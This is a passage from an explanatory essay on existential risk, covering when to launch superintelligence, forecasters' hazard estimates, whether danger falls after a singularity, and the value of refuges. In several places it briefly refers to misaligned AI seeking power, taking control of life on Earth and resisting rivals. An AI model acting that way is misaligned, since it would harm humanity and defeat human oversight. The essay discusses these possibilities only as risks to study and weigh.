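The best launch date is where this product stops rising. Its rate of change is exp(−*mt*) × [−*r*′(*t*) − *m*(1 − *r*(*t*))], where *r*′(*t*) is the rate of change of the transition risk, so waiting improves the odds until

−*r*′(*t*) = *m*(1 − *r*(*t*))

The left side is how much the transition risk falls each year. The right side is the background hazard multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed, because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have killed everyone.

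Suppose the background hazard is 0.2% a year and the transition risk *r* after *t* years is 10% × exp(−0.1*t*), which starts at 10% and falls by about a tenth each year. The yearly fall in transition risk is 0.1 × *r*, so the condition becomes 0.1 × *r* = 0.002 × (1 − *r*). This gives *r* = 0.002/0.102, or about 2.0%, which safety work reaches after about 16 years. The background risk over those 16 years is 3.2%, which brings the total risk to 5.1%, compared with 10% for an immediate launch.

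Here the years before the singularity carry more total risk than its arrival, even though the arrival is more dangerous per year. If the arrival lasts one year, that year is about ten times as dangerous as any year before it.

Other invented figures give quite different results:

| Background hazard per year | Transition risk today | Rate at which it falls per year | Best wait | Risk in the run-up | Risk at arrival | Total risk |
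|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 10% | 16 years | 3.2% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 10% | 30 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 year | 0.9% | 9.1% | 9.95% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 10% | 32 years | 6.3% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 1% | none | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 150 years | 13.9% | 4.8% | 18.0% |

If waiting is worthwhile at all, the risk at the best launch date is *m*/(*m* + *k*), where *k* is the rate at which safety work lowers the danger. This doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a more dangerous system calls for a longer wait, but the risk worth accepting at launch stays the same.

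The last row, with a very high starting risk and slow progress, is close to the outlook of Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who accepted those figures would wait about 150 years, and the background risk over that time would be nearly three times the risk at launch. So even someone with an extreme fear of the arrival can end up with a plan in which most of the remaining danger comes before it, provided that the world can wait that long.

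The launch may not happen at the best date. With the figures in the first row, a launch after five years would carry about 1.0% background risk beforehand and 6.1% risk at the arrival. The arrival is the larger risk for any launch in about the first 13 years. It would therefore be the greater danger if competition forced an early launch, but if the world waited for the best date, the years before would carry more risk.

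The exact date matters less than avoiding a rush. Launching after 10 or 25 years instead of 16 would raise the total risk only from 5.1% to a little under 6%.

A government might still rush if it acts on the danger to itself rather than to humanity as a whole. In the third row, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would wait about a year and accept a 9.1% risk at launch. If the hazard to humanity is 0.2% a year, 9.1% is more than four times the transition risk that is best for everyone.

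The model's weakest assumption is that the background hazard stays constant. If the hazard never falls, waiting forever makes extinction certain, so launching even a very dangerous system eventually becomes the better choice. But people can lower the hazard without superintelligence, for example by reducing nuclear arsenals or detecting new pathogens sooner. The hazard can also rise, and the reasons to expect more biological danger and a greater temptation to attack are strongest in the last years before superintelligence arrives. A sharp enough rise would make further waiting a mistake even if safety research were still going well.

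### Short and long timelines

McAleese estimated each part of the same trade-off separately. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each year of research would lower this by one percentage point, so making such a system safe would take about 50 years. He compared this with state risks such as nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroids. On Ord's figures, these add only 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than a year of research would remove. McAleese concludes that if there were no other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

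But humanity faces other dangerous transitions too. If AI arrives early, humanity will have had little preparation, but a well-behaved superintelligence could then help with everything that follows. If AI arrives late, safety research will have had more time, but people may have had to survive synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unforeseen inventions without that help. McAleese's figure of 8% for these other step risks is close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese thinks an earlier arrival might lower total risk if the other step risks are larger than the AI risk or growing, and that a later arrival would lower it if they are small or shrinking.

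The result also depends on when the other step risks occur. Spread over a century, their combined 8% comes to less than 0.1% a year, so on McAleese's guesses a ten-year delay would raise the chance of survival from 50% to nearly 60%. If the whole 8% fell within those ten years, the delay would raise it only to about 55%. The other transitions may well cluster just before the arrival, because AI that speeds up science would speed up all of them.

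McAleese defends his rough estimates by saying that existential risks differ by orders of magnitude, so a figure only needs to be about the right size. That defence works for the state risks, because safety progress could be a hundred times slower than he assumed and still outweigh them. It doesn't work for the other transitions, where a tenfold error would make the gain from a year's delay about equal to the loss.

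A delay could also make AI itself more dangerous, a possibility the simple model excludes. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while nobody builds a superintelligence, many small teams may later be able to build one, including teams that can't afford safety staff. A war between great powers could also increase competition and end cooperation on safety. McAleese therefore prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones. This could give humanity more time for AI safety without adding as much risk from other sources, although he admits the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

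### Risky surgery for people now alive

Bostrom also counts the people who die before superintelligence arrives, whom the other models leave out. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the disease is fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure ageing and most diseases.

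In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, their yearly chance of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

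Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, and 1,400 years corresponds to a rate *m*₁ of 0.07%. In his model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

If safety work lowers the risk by about 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 19%. A system that starts with a 10% risk should therefore be launched at once, whereas the first row of the table above gives a wait of 16 years. For a starting risk of 50%, the wait is about 9 years by this calculation and about 32 years in the first row of the table.

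The results differ because the 2.5% is a person's chance of dying within a year, mostly from diseases of old age, while the 0.2% in the earlier example was the chance of a catastrophe for all of humanity. Bostrom's result therefore doesn't show that the years before the singularity are especially dangerous for humanity, and a backup civilisation would not prevent most of the deaths he counts.

His yearly death rate of 2.5% is also too high for the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but real death rates start low and climb with age. Using 0.8% in the formula instead lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 7%, and waiting a few years becomes worthwhile even for the system that starts at 10%.

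Bostrom's fuller models separate the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its development and its full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of that pause, once researchers have the real system to study, and then to slow down. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the length of the pause should depend on safety tests, with earlier deployment if the system keeps passing and later deployment if it keeps failing.

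The pause could itself be dangerous. Bostrom thinks that if the general death rate changes sharply when AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than to fall, because systems close to AGI might help spread biological weapons or set off a major war. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause becomes only modestly shorter. But this calculation covers ordinary deaths, and he doesn't work out the effect of a doubled risk of extinction.

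The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects above all to counting only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work is famous for stressing how many people might live in the future, and extinction would also prevent those lives. If they count, a delay of a few decades matters much less than a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile.

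Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He suspects that most would reject outright an offer of life to the age of 1,000 in return for a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, even if that chance was only 1%. Nobody has asked them, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom sees this as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that developers may use to justify hurrying. Whatever the motive, excluding future generations determines the answer. The models also leave out outcomes in which people survive under permanent oppression, which some would consider worse than death.

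### What forecasters expect by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The models above need a figure for background hazard, and one of the most careful attempts to estimate it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-term questions). Participants wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. This gave them a reason to think carefully, but possibly also to conform.

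*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives medians for three dates. If *F*₁ is the chance of catastrophe by one date and *F*₂ the chance by a later one, the average hazard between them is

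*h* = [ln(1 − *F*₁) − ln(1 − *F*₂)] / years between the dates

For example, the superforecasters gave 3.85% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100, which comes to 0.11% a year for the second half of the century. The same conversion gives these average yearly hazards:

| Median forecast | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
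| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

These figures are rough because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another. In the superforecasters' estimates, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises by about half after 2030 and falls back after 2050. Nuclear war accounts for more than half of the risk before 2030.

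The superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. On these forecasts, some people would survive most of the long-standing dangers in the years before a singularity, and AI is the main extinction risk. Some participants doubted that even AI would kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and a machine would gain little from hunting them down, but others replied that AI would only have to succeed once.

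*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) makes a similar conversion for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. For engineered pathogens, the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' figures hardly change, at 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%. Both groups' figures fit a time of perils for biology, but Clancy calls this weak evidence. There were only 14 biosecurity experts, and most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

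The estimated risk depends far more on whether one believes the experts or the superforecasters than on whether one considers the decades before or after 2050. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do.

Other informed people are more pessimistic than either group. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives its writer's earlier estimate of 33% for the risk of extinction from AI alone, and expresses unease that both groups came out so far below that and below Ord's total of 16%. Part of the gap with Ord arises because his figure runs to 2120 and includes existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

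The people who work on these risks haven't become less worried since then either. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them chose this work because they think the danger is high, so their answers don't represent expert opinion in general. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the risk would be about 0.4% a year, but they probably don't expect it to be even, because their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

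### Calendar dates and stages of AI

None of these forecasts can show how much of the risk comes from the run-up and how much from the arrival. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI is harmless but expects a steady background risk of catastrophe of 0.25% a year from 2031 to 2050. Another expects no background risk, but thinks AI will arrive in one of those twenty years, each equally likely, and bring a 5% chance of catastrophe. Both would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 2.5% by 2040 and about 5% by 2050, although they disagree completely about whether the danger lies in the run-up or the arrival.

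Uncertainty about when AI will arrive therefore flattens any peak in the forecasts. The low hump in the table is compatible with a very dangerous year or two whose timing forecasters didn't know, but also with no peak at the arrival.

Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates have a similar limitation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could, among other things, build a payment processing site from scratch without help. Such answers help to date a stage of AI, but they don't estimate how dangerous that stage would be.

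In a later survey, the tournament's organisers came closer to the right question by asking participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who replied had previously put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and under this assumption they put the chance of extinction at 1%. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. This suggests that both groups connect much of the extinction risk with AGI. But the conditional question didn't specify a cause of extinction and covered all the years up to 2100, so the answers don't show how much of the risk comes from a war before AGI, a takeover during its arrival or a disaster decades later.

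Forecasters could give separate probabilities for a catastrophe before AGI, within two years after it arrives, and later. They would also need to agree on a test for when AGI has arrived.

The forecasting record so far gives little help in choosing between superforecasters and experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, covering near-term matters such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters' usual advantage on short-term questions therefore isn't a strong reason to prefer their much lower estimates of extinction risk.

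Forecasters seem to expect too little AI progress more often than too much. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The tournament's forecasts are older, since participants stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT's release.

Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would improve could still be right that it is unlikely to kill everyone. But some participants gave low figures partly because they doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time. As that reason weakens, the answers they gave when told to assume AGI become more relevant than the lower ones they gave without that assumption.

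Faster progress also leaves less time for background risk to accumulate and for safety work, which is why the arrival accounted for most of the risk in the first example's five-year launch. If forecasters have expected AI too late, the arrival is probably a larger share of the danger than their forecasts imply, unless the last years before it are far more dangerous than the years so far.

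## Would the danger fall after a singularity?

The danger peaks at the singularity only if the years after it are safer. Binder simply assumed in his model that a successful launch of superintelligence ends all further risk. People who think humanity is living through a "time of perils" expect the yearly risk to fall, but they disagree about what would lower it.

### Seven reasons to expect a fall

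Shulman's forecast that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries rests on seven developments, which the EA Forum entry on the time of perils lists:

- Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter.
- Local production shortens supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
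- Settlements in space survive disasters that are confined to one place.
- Aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims fit human interests, blocks misaligned AI and many other threats.
- Advanced technology keeps policies stable, so that AI police systems could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The last two depend directly on AI being aligned, since a police system with aims of its own would be a new threat. The other five could in principle come about without advanced AI, but they would do little against a hostile AI that already controlled the factories and the power supply. In practice, then, all seven depend on humanity surviving the arrival of advanced AI.

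Permanent enforcement is also the item on the list with the greatest potential for harm as well as good. The technology that upholds a peace treaty for a billion years could keep an oppressive government in power for just as long. In Ord's "world in chains", the risk of another catastrophe might be very low, but only because a permanent one has already happened.

### What a later fall is worth

The value of surviving this century depends heavily on what comes after it. Thorstad (2022) worked this out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model based on one of Ord's, and developed it further in *High risk, low reward*.

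In the simplest version, each century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives

value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, whereas at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

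Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it brings the value of this century plus that of the future after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The result does not depend on the size of the risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out in a later century, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same whether that risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely gains no more than the value of one century.

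If the risk falls to *q* in every later century, surviving this one is worth *v*/*q*, and the gain becomes

*fr* × *v*/*q* = *frv*/*q*

If the current risk is 20%, the later risk is 0.01%, and our work cuts the current risk by a tenth, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × *v*/0.0001 = 200*v*. If the risk instead stayed at 20%, the same work would gain 0.1*v*, which is 2,000 times less.

Thorstad argues against the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because the risk is so high. He tried several other ways to reconcile high risk with astronomical value. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2%. With constant value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth gains only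 about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine tenths gains only 45*v*. Anyone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore also believe that the risk will fall later.

### Why the fall must be soon, large and lasting

If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, the gain from the same work is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

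The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The rest is the value of the safe period, reduced by the chance that people die in one of the other dangerous centuries. For a 20% risk and a one-tenth cut, the formula gives these gains:

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
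| 1% | 2.0*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend. If they can look forward to a long life afterwards, they should spend a great deal on staying alive. If the same daily risk lasts a whole year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time.

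The gains in the table depend on the safe period never ending. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% after this century, stays there for a hundred centuries and then returns to 20%, the gain is about 2*v*, a hundredth of the 200*v* from permanent safety.

These conditions are much stricter than those for a peak in the ordinary sense. If the risk fell from 20% a century to 1%, this would have been humanity's most dangerous century, yet the top row of the table gives a gain of only 2*v*. Thorstad's algebra is therefore compatible with a peak, but it removes some of the moral importance that people attach to one. The case for a shelter to protect the next few generations needs only the peak, while a case based on the trillions who might live later also needs the long safe period.

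### Wisdom and other planets

Thorstad also doubts that the risk will fall, at least by the routes he examines. People think the risk is high now because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how our ability to control technology will outgrow its destructive power.

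Sagan's answer was that humanity must become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire "civilisational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this short on detail, and he estimates how much unity would help. A country with 5% of the world's population already bears about 5% of the harm from any global disaster, and India and China each have more than 15% of the population. A single decision-maker for the whole world would represent at most twenty times as many people as such a country, so Thorstad concludes that unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. The fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%, by comparison, is a factor of 2,000.

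The arithmetic understates the benefit of unity, though, because it counts only how much a government cares about a given danger, and some dangers exist because governments are divided. A united world would have no rival to attack over AI and less reason to rush an unsafe system into use. Still, nobody has shown that the world is about to unite. Similarly, voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

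Space settlement would remove most natural risk, because two planets are very unlikely to suffer an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption in quick succession. But natural risk is a tiny share of Ord's total risk estimate. Even if settlement also removed all the risk he assigns to nuclear war and climate change, the total would fall only from 16.7% to about 16.5%.

The rest of the danger comes mainly from AI, engineered pandemics and threats nobody has foreseen. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take control of all life on Earth couldn't deal with a few colonists on Mars, or that a group able to infect everyone on Earth couldn't get its pathogen there. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years of warning before a disaster reached the next star. Thorstad accepts this, but such a civilisation is many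 millennia away.

His pathogen example is most convincing for a deliberate attack. An accidental leak from a laboratory on Earth might never reach Mars, and a colony would at least have time to seal itself off. If AI is a danger that humanity passes through once, settlement would also remove a larger share of the risk that remained afterwards. So space settlement may be a poor way to end the time of perils, but it could still help keep the risk low once something else has ended it.

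### What AI would have to do

Thorstad leaves open the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks, because he thinks the issues are too difficult to settle in one paper. If his other arguments succeed, the case for a fall in danger depends more heavily on AI.

David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined that route in *Charting the precipice* (2023). He lists 18 premises that the AI version of the argument may need, from the likelihood that misaligned AI seeks power to the moral worth of future lives. Five of them concern the fall in risk.

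The danger would fall only if an aligned AI could also solve the other existential risks. If biological attacks remain easier to carry out than to defend against, the AI might be able to prevent them only through surveillance so close that people would refuse to accept it. Supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts might be beyond any machine's power to prevent, and wars between great powers could be harder still, especially if AI speeds up the arms race. Developers may also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, which would leave it less able to deal with the other risks.

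The AI would then have to stop anyone from building a misaligned rival and stay aligned itself through every later version. Bernard cites *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, as the main attempt to show that this is possible. It suggests that a dominant aligned AI could probably resist challengers, but Bernard regards such claims as speculative. Alignment also doesn't determine whom the AI serves, so an AI that faithfully obeys its owner becomes a danger if the owner is a tyrant or a terrorist. The last of the five premises is that the AI would foresee any currently unknown danger that arises.

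If each of the five premises had an independent 75% chance of being true, there would be a 24% chance that all five are true. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. The premises aren't really independent, because an AI capable enough to stop pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a rival AI, and this raises the chance that all five are true. Nobody has good figures for any of the premises, and Bernard declines to give his own.

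He does illustrate the chance of all 18 together, which is 0.56% if each has a 75% chance and 0.00038% if each has a 50% chance. He warns against taking these numbers seriously. Multiplying many uncertain steps tends to produce a misleadingly small result, and some of the steps may be unnecessary. Several are also irrelevant to whether the danger falls. For example, the welfare of farm animals in future centuries affects how good survival would be, but not how likely it is.

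### How much confidence is enough

Even a modest chance of a large fall changes Thorstad's result. Let *p* be the probability that the risk drops from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and suppose that it otherwise stays at 20% forever. The expected gain from the one-tenth cut is

*p* × 200*v* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1*v*

With a probability of 10% this is about 20*v*, and with 1% it is about 2*v*. A chance of 1 in 2,000 is enough to double the value of the work. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a lasting safe state, and a probability that high would preserve at least half the value that certainty would give.

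Doubt about the present level of risk doesn't have the same effect. If the risk is constant, the gain is *fv* whether that risk is 20% or 0.01% per century, so someone unsure between the two should still expect a gain of *fv*. The gain is large only if high risk now and low risk later occur in the same possible future. A person who combines the danger from one scenario with the long future from another will overestimate what their work can achieve.

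A sceptic can also ask why the combination deserves even 1%, since most quantities that rise sharply don't then fall by a factor of 2,000 and stay low for good. The fall looks less strange beside humanity's past, because on Ord's figures the present is the unusual period. He estimates the risk from all natural causes combined at 0.01% per century, so a fall to that level would only return people to the danger they lived with before 1945. It remains doubtful whether people can get back to that level without giving up the technology that raised the risk.

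Bernard thinks it is reasonable to assign a low probability to the full AI version of the argument, including all its moral premises. He says anyone who relies on this argument alone must be comfortable acting on a less than 1% chance of an enormous benefit. That is a fair criticism of claims that reducing existential risk outweighs everything else, but ordinary precautions need a much weaker justification. A 20% chance of extinction within a century would be worth reducing for the sake of people already alive, as Thorstad accepts.

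### One dangerous passage or many

Survival looks so unlikely in Thorstad's long dangerous periods because each century brings a new 20% risk, which leaves humanity only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. Much of the expected danger from AI, though, is a transition risk, which is faced only once. If the arrival of AI carries a 20% risk and comes at an unknown time in the next ten centuries, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the whole period. Someone estimating the risk century by century would see ten mildly dangerous centuries, although only one event is dangerous.

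On this view, reducing the transition risk can still be worthwhile when the date of AI's arrival is uncertain. Work that cuts the risk by a tenth keeps nearly all its value whether AI arrives soon or in 500 years, as long as the work is still useful then.

The objection to the transition argument is that some transitions create a permanent danger. The invention of nuclear weapons did, and AI might too if companies and governments kept building new systems, each of which could go wrong. AI is a one-time danger only if the first successful system, or the institutions around it, can reliably prevent later failures. The argument therefore depends on one of the premises Bernard found speculative.

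Humanity may also face several periods of unusually high risk, which Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* calls the Great Filters Hypothesis. The time of perils is the special case with one filter, so the general version is more plausible. Extra filters would weaken the argument less than a permanently high risk would. If humanity survived the first filter and then faced three more, each with a 20% chance of extinction, it would still have a 51% chance of surviving those three.

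The same work extends Ord's model to 20 scenarios, which combine patterns of risk with ways the value of the future might grow. Risk may stay constant, decline, or return in dangerous periods called filters. Value may stay level, grow steadily or faster, or rise quickly and then level off as humanity reaches its limits. Rethink Priorities found that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which needs many assumptions.

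The value was finite in all 20, so a scenario given a minuscule probability can't overwhelm the others through an infinite reward. But a finite reward can still be extremely large, and the overall answer depends strongly on how much weight each scenario gets.

An intervention's value also depended heavily on its persistence, meaning how long its effect lasts. An intervention can be very valuable only if its persistence is fairly high, which may be implausible. A treaty that governments abandon after twenty years does little about an AI that arrives ten years later, while a safety method that every later developer adopts might keep working for centuries. Extending an effect adds the most value when the effect is short-lived, and each further extension adds less.

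### Growth and spending on safety

Economists have proposed a way the danger could fall without superintelligence. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose if everyone dies, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists likewise expect pollution to rise while a country industrialises and fall once it is wealthy, a hump-shaped pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve.

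Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020, in a model that Thorstad ranks among the best arguments for the time of perils. Some workers in it produce consumer goods, *C*, and others produce safety, *H*. The hazard rate is

δ = δ₀ × *C*ᵃ/*H*ᵇ

where *a* is how strongly consumption raises the risk, *b* is how strongly safety lowers it, and δ₀ is a constant. The hazard therefore grows at roughly *a* times the growth rate of consumption minus *b* times the growth rate of safety. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year and safety by 1%, the hazard rises by about 1% a year and doubles in 70 years. If people later shift their effort so that consumption grows by 1% and safety by 4%, it falls by about 3% a year and halves every 23 years. Aschenbrenner proved that, under a range of conditions, the best use of resources produces a hump of this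 kind and gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

Thorstad objects that most of the feared risk, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, comes from new technology, whereas in this model it comes from consumption. Research meant to provide safety can also create danger. Ord, for example, is wary of developing systems to deflect asteroids because they might be used to steer one towards Earth. The result also assumes that the world spends its money in the best way. Each country would suffer only part of the damage from a global disaster and would like others to pay for preventing it, so the world is likely to spend too little on prevention.

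In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell partly answer the objection about consumption. In their model, technology itself can create or reduce risk, and they argue that faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. The reason is easiest to see with background risk. If the world needs 200 years of progress to become safe and faces a hazard of 0.2% a year until then, the total risk is 33%. If progress runs twice as fast and the yearly hazard is unchanged, the world becomes safe in 100 years and the total risk is 18%.

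However, faster growth does not reduce a risk that comes with each invention rather than each year. It increases that risk if people need time to learn how to handle one invention before the next arrives. Faster growth is therefore a better remedy for the danger from nuclear arsenals than for the danger from AI.

A singularity could also change the balance between the two kinds of output. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year and safety by only 20%, the hazard in the formula above would rise by about 10% a year. A hazard of 0.1% would reach 1% in 23 years. If AI instead sped up safety work more than everything else, the hazard would fall just as sharply. The years after a singularity could therefore be the safest or the most dangerous, depending on which kind of work people assigned to AI. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), conclude that even a small probability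 of catastrophe from transformative AI would justify large spending on safety.

### The most influential time

In a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubted that the present is the "hinge of history", the time when a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. He argued that if humanity has a long future, that time could fall in any of a great many centuries, so we would need strong evidence to conclude that it is now. People have also been getting better at understanding how to improve the future. This gives later generations an advantage, so it may be wise to save resources for them.

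This argument's starting point is weaker for extinction than for influence in general. People in a later century can have great influence only if humanity survives until then, and resources saved for them are wasted if it doesn't. A high risk now, followed by a lasting fall, would therefore be the kind of evidence MacAskill asks for.

His later work gives more weight to the near future. Forethought's *better futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation where he works, includes a section headed "Persistent path-dependence is likely, soon". Path-dependence means that early choices keep shaping events long afterwards. According to the essay, it could come about through greater control over the future and less disruption, which resemble the stable policies on Shulman's list. These could make extinction much less likely, but could also make it much harder for later generations to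 correct earlier mistakes.

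## Which catastrophes could a backup civilisation survive?

A backup is useful only if a disaster ruins civilisation elsewhere but spares the backup. For a refuge, meaning a backup that shelters living people, it must also be true that any survivors outside couldn't rebuild civilisation themselves and that the people inside can later resettle the world.

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a similar test in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when others couldn't.

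The chance that a refuge restores civilisation is the product of three probabilities. If a catastrophe that ends civilisation outside has a 5% chance of happening, the refuge has a 40% chance of surviving it, and its people then have a 50% chance of resettling the world, the result is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%. If any of the three probabilities is zero, so is the result, which is why thicker walls don't help if the land outside never becomes habitable again.

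### Why Beckstead found few suitable disasters

Beckstead asked in which of the catastrophes proposed by other writers a refuge would make the difference. He called some "overkill", such as hostile aliens or a runaway AI, which would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Others are "underkill". Rock breaks under too much pressure, so earthquakes can't get much stronger than the one in Chile in 1960, which was very far from a global catastrophe. A refuge also wouldn't make the difference in the case of climate change, supernovae or gamma-ray bursts, because they could damage the environment for longer than people could wait in any refuge.

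Beckstead found only two cases in which the people in a refuge might be the sole survivors. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread radioactive cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.26 years. About 3% of its radiation would remain after 26 years. People might need decades of food underground, but shelters when he wrote generally held about a year's supply at most. However, nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and the fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everyone.

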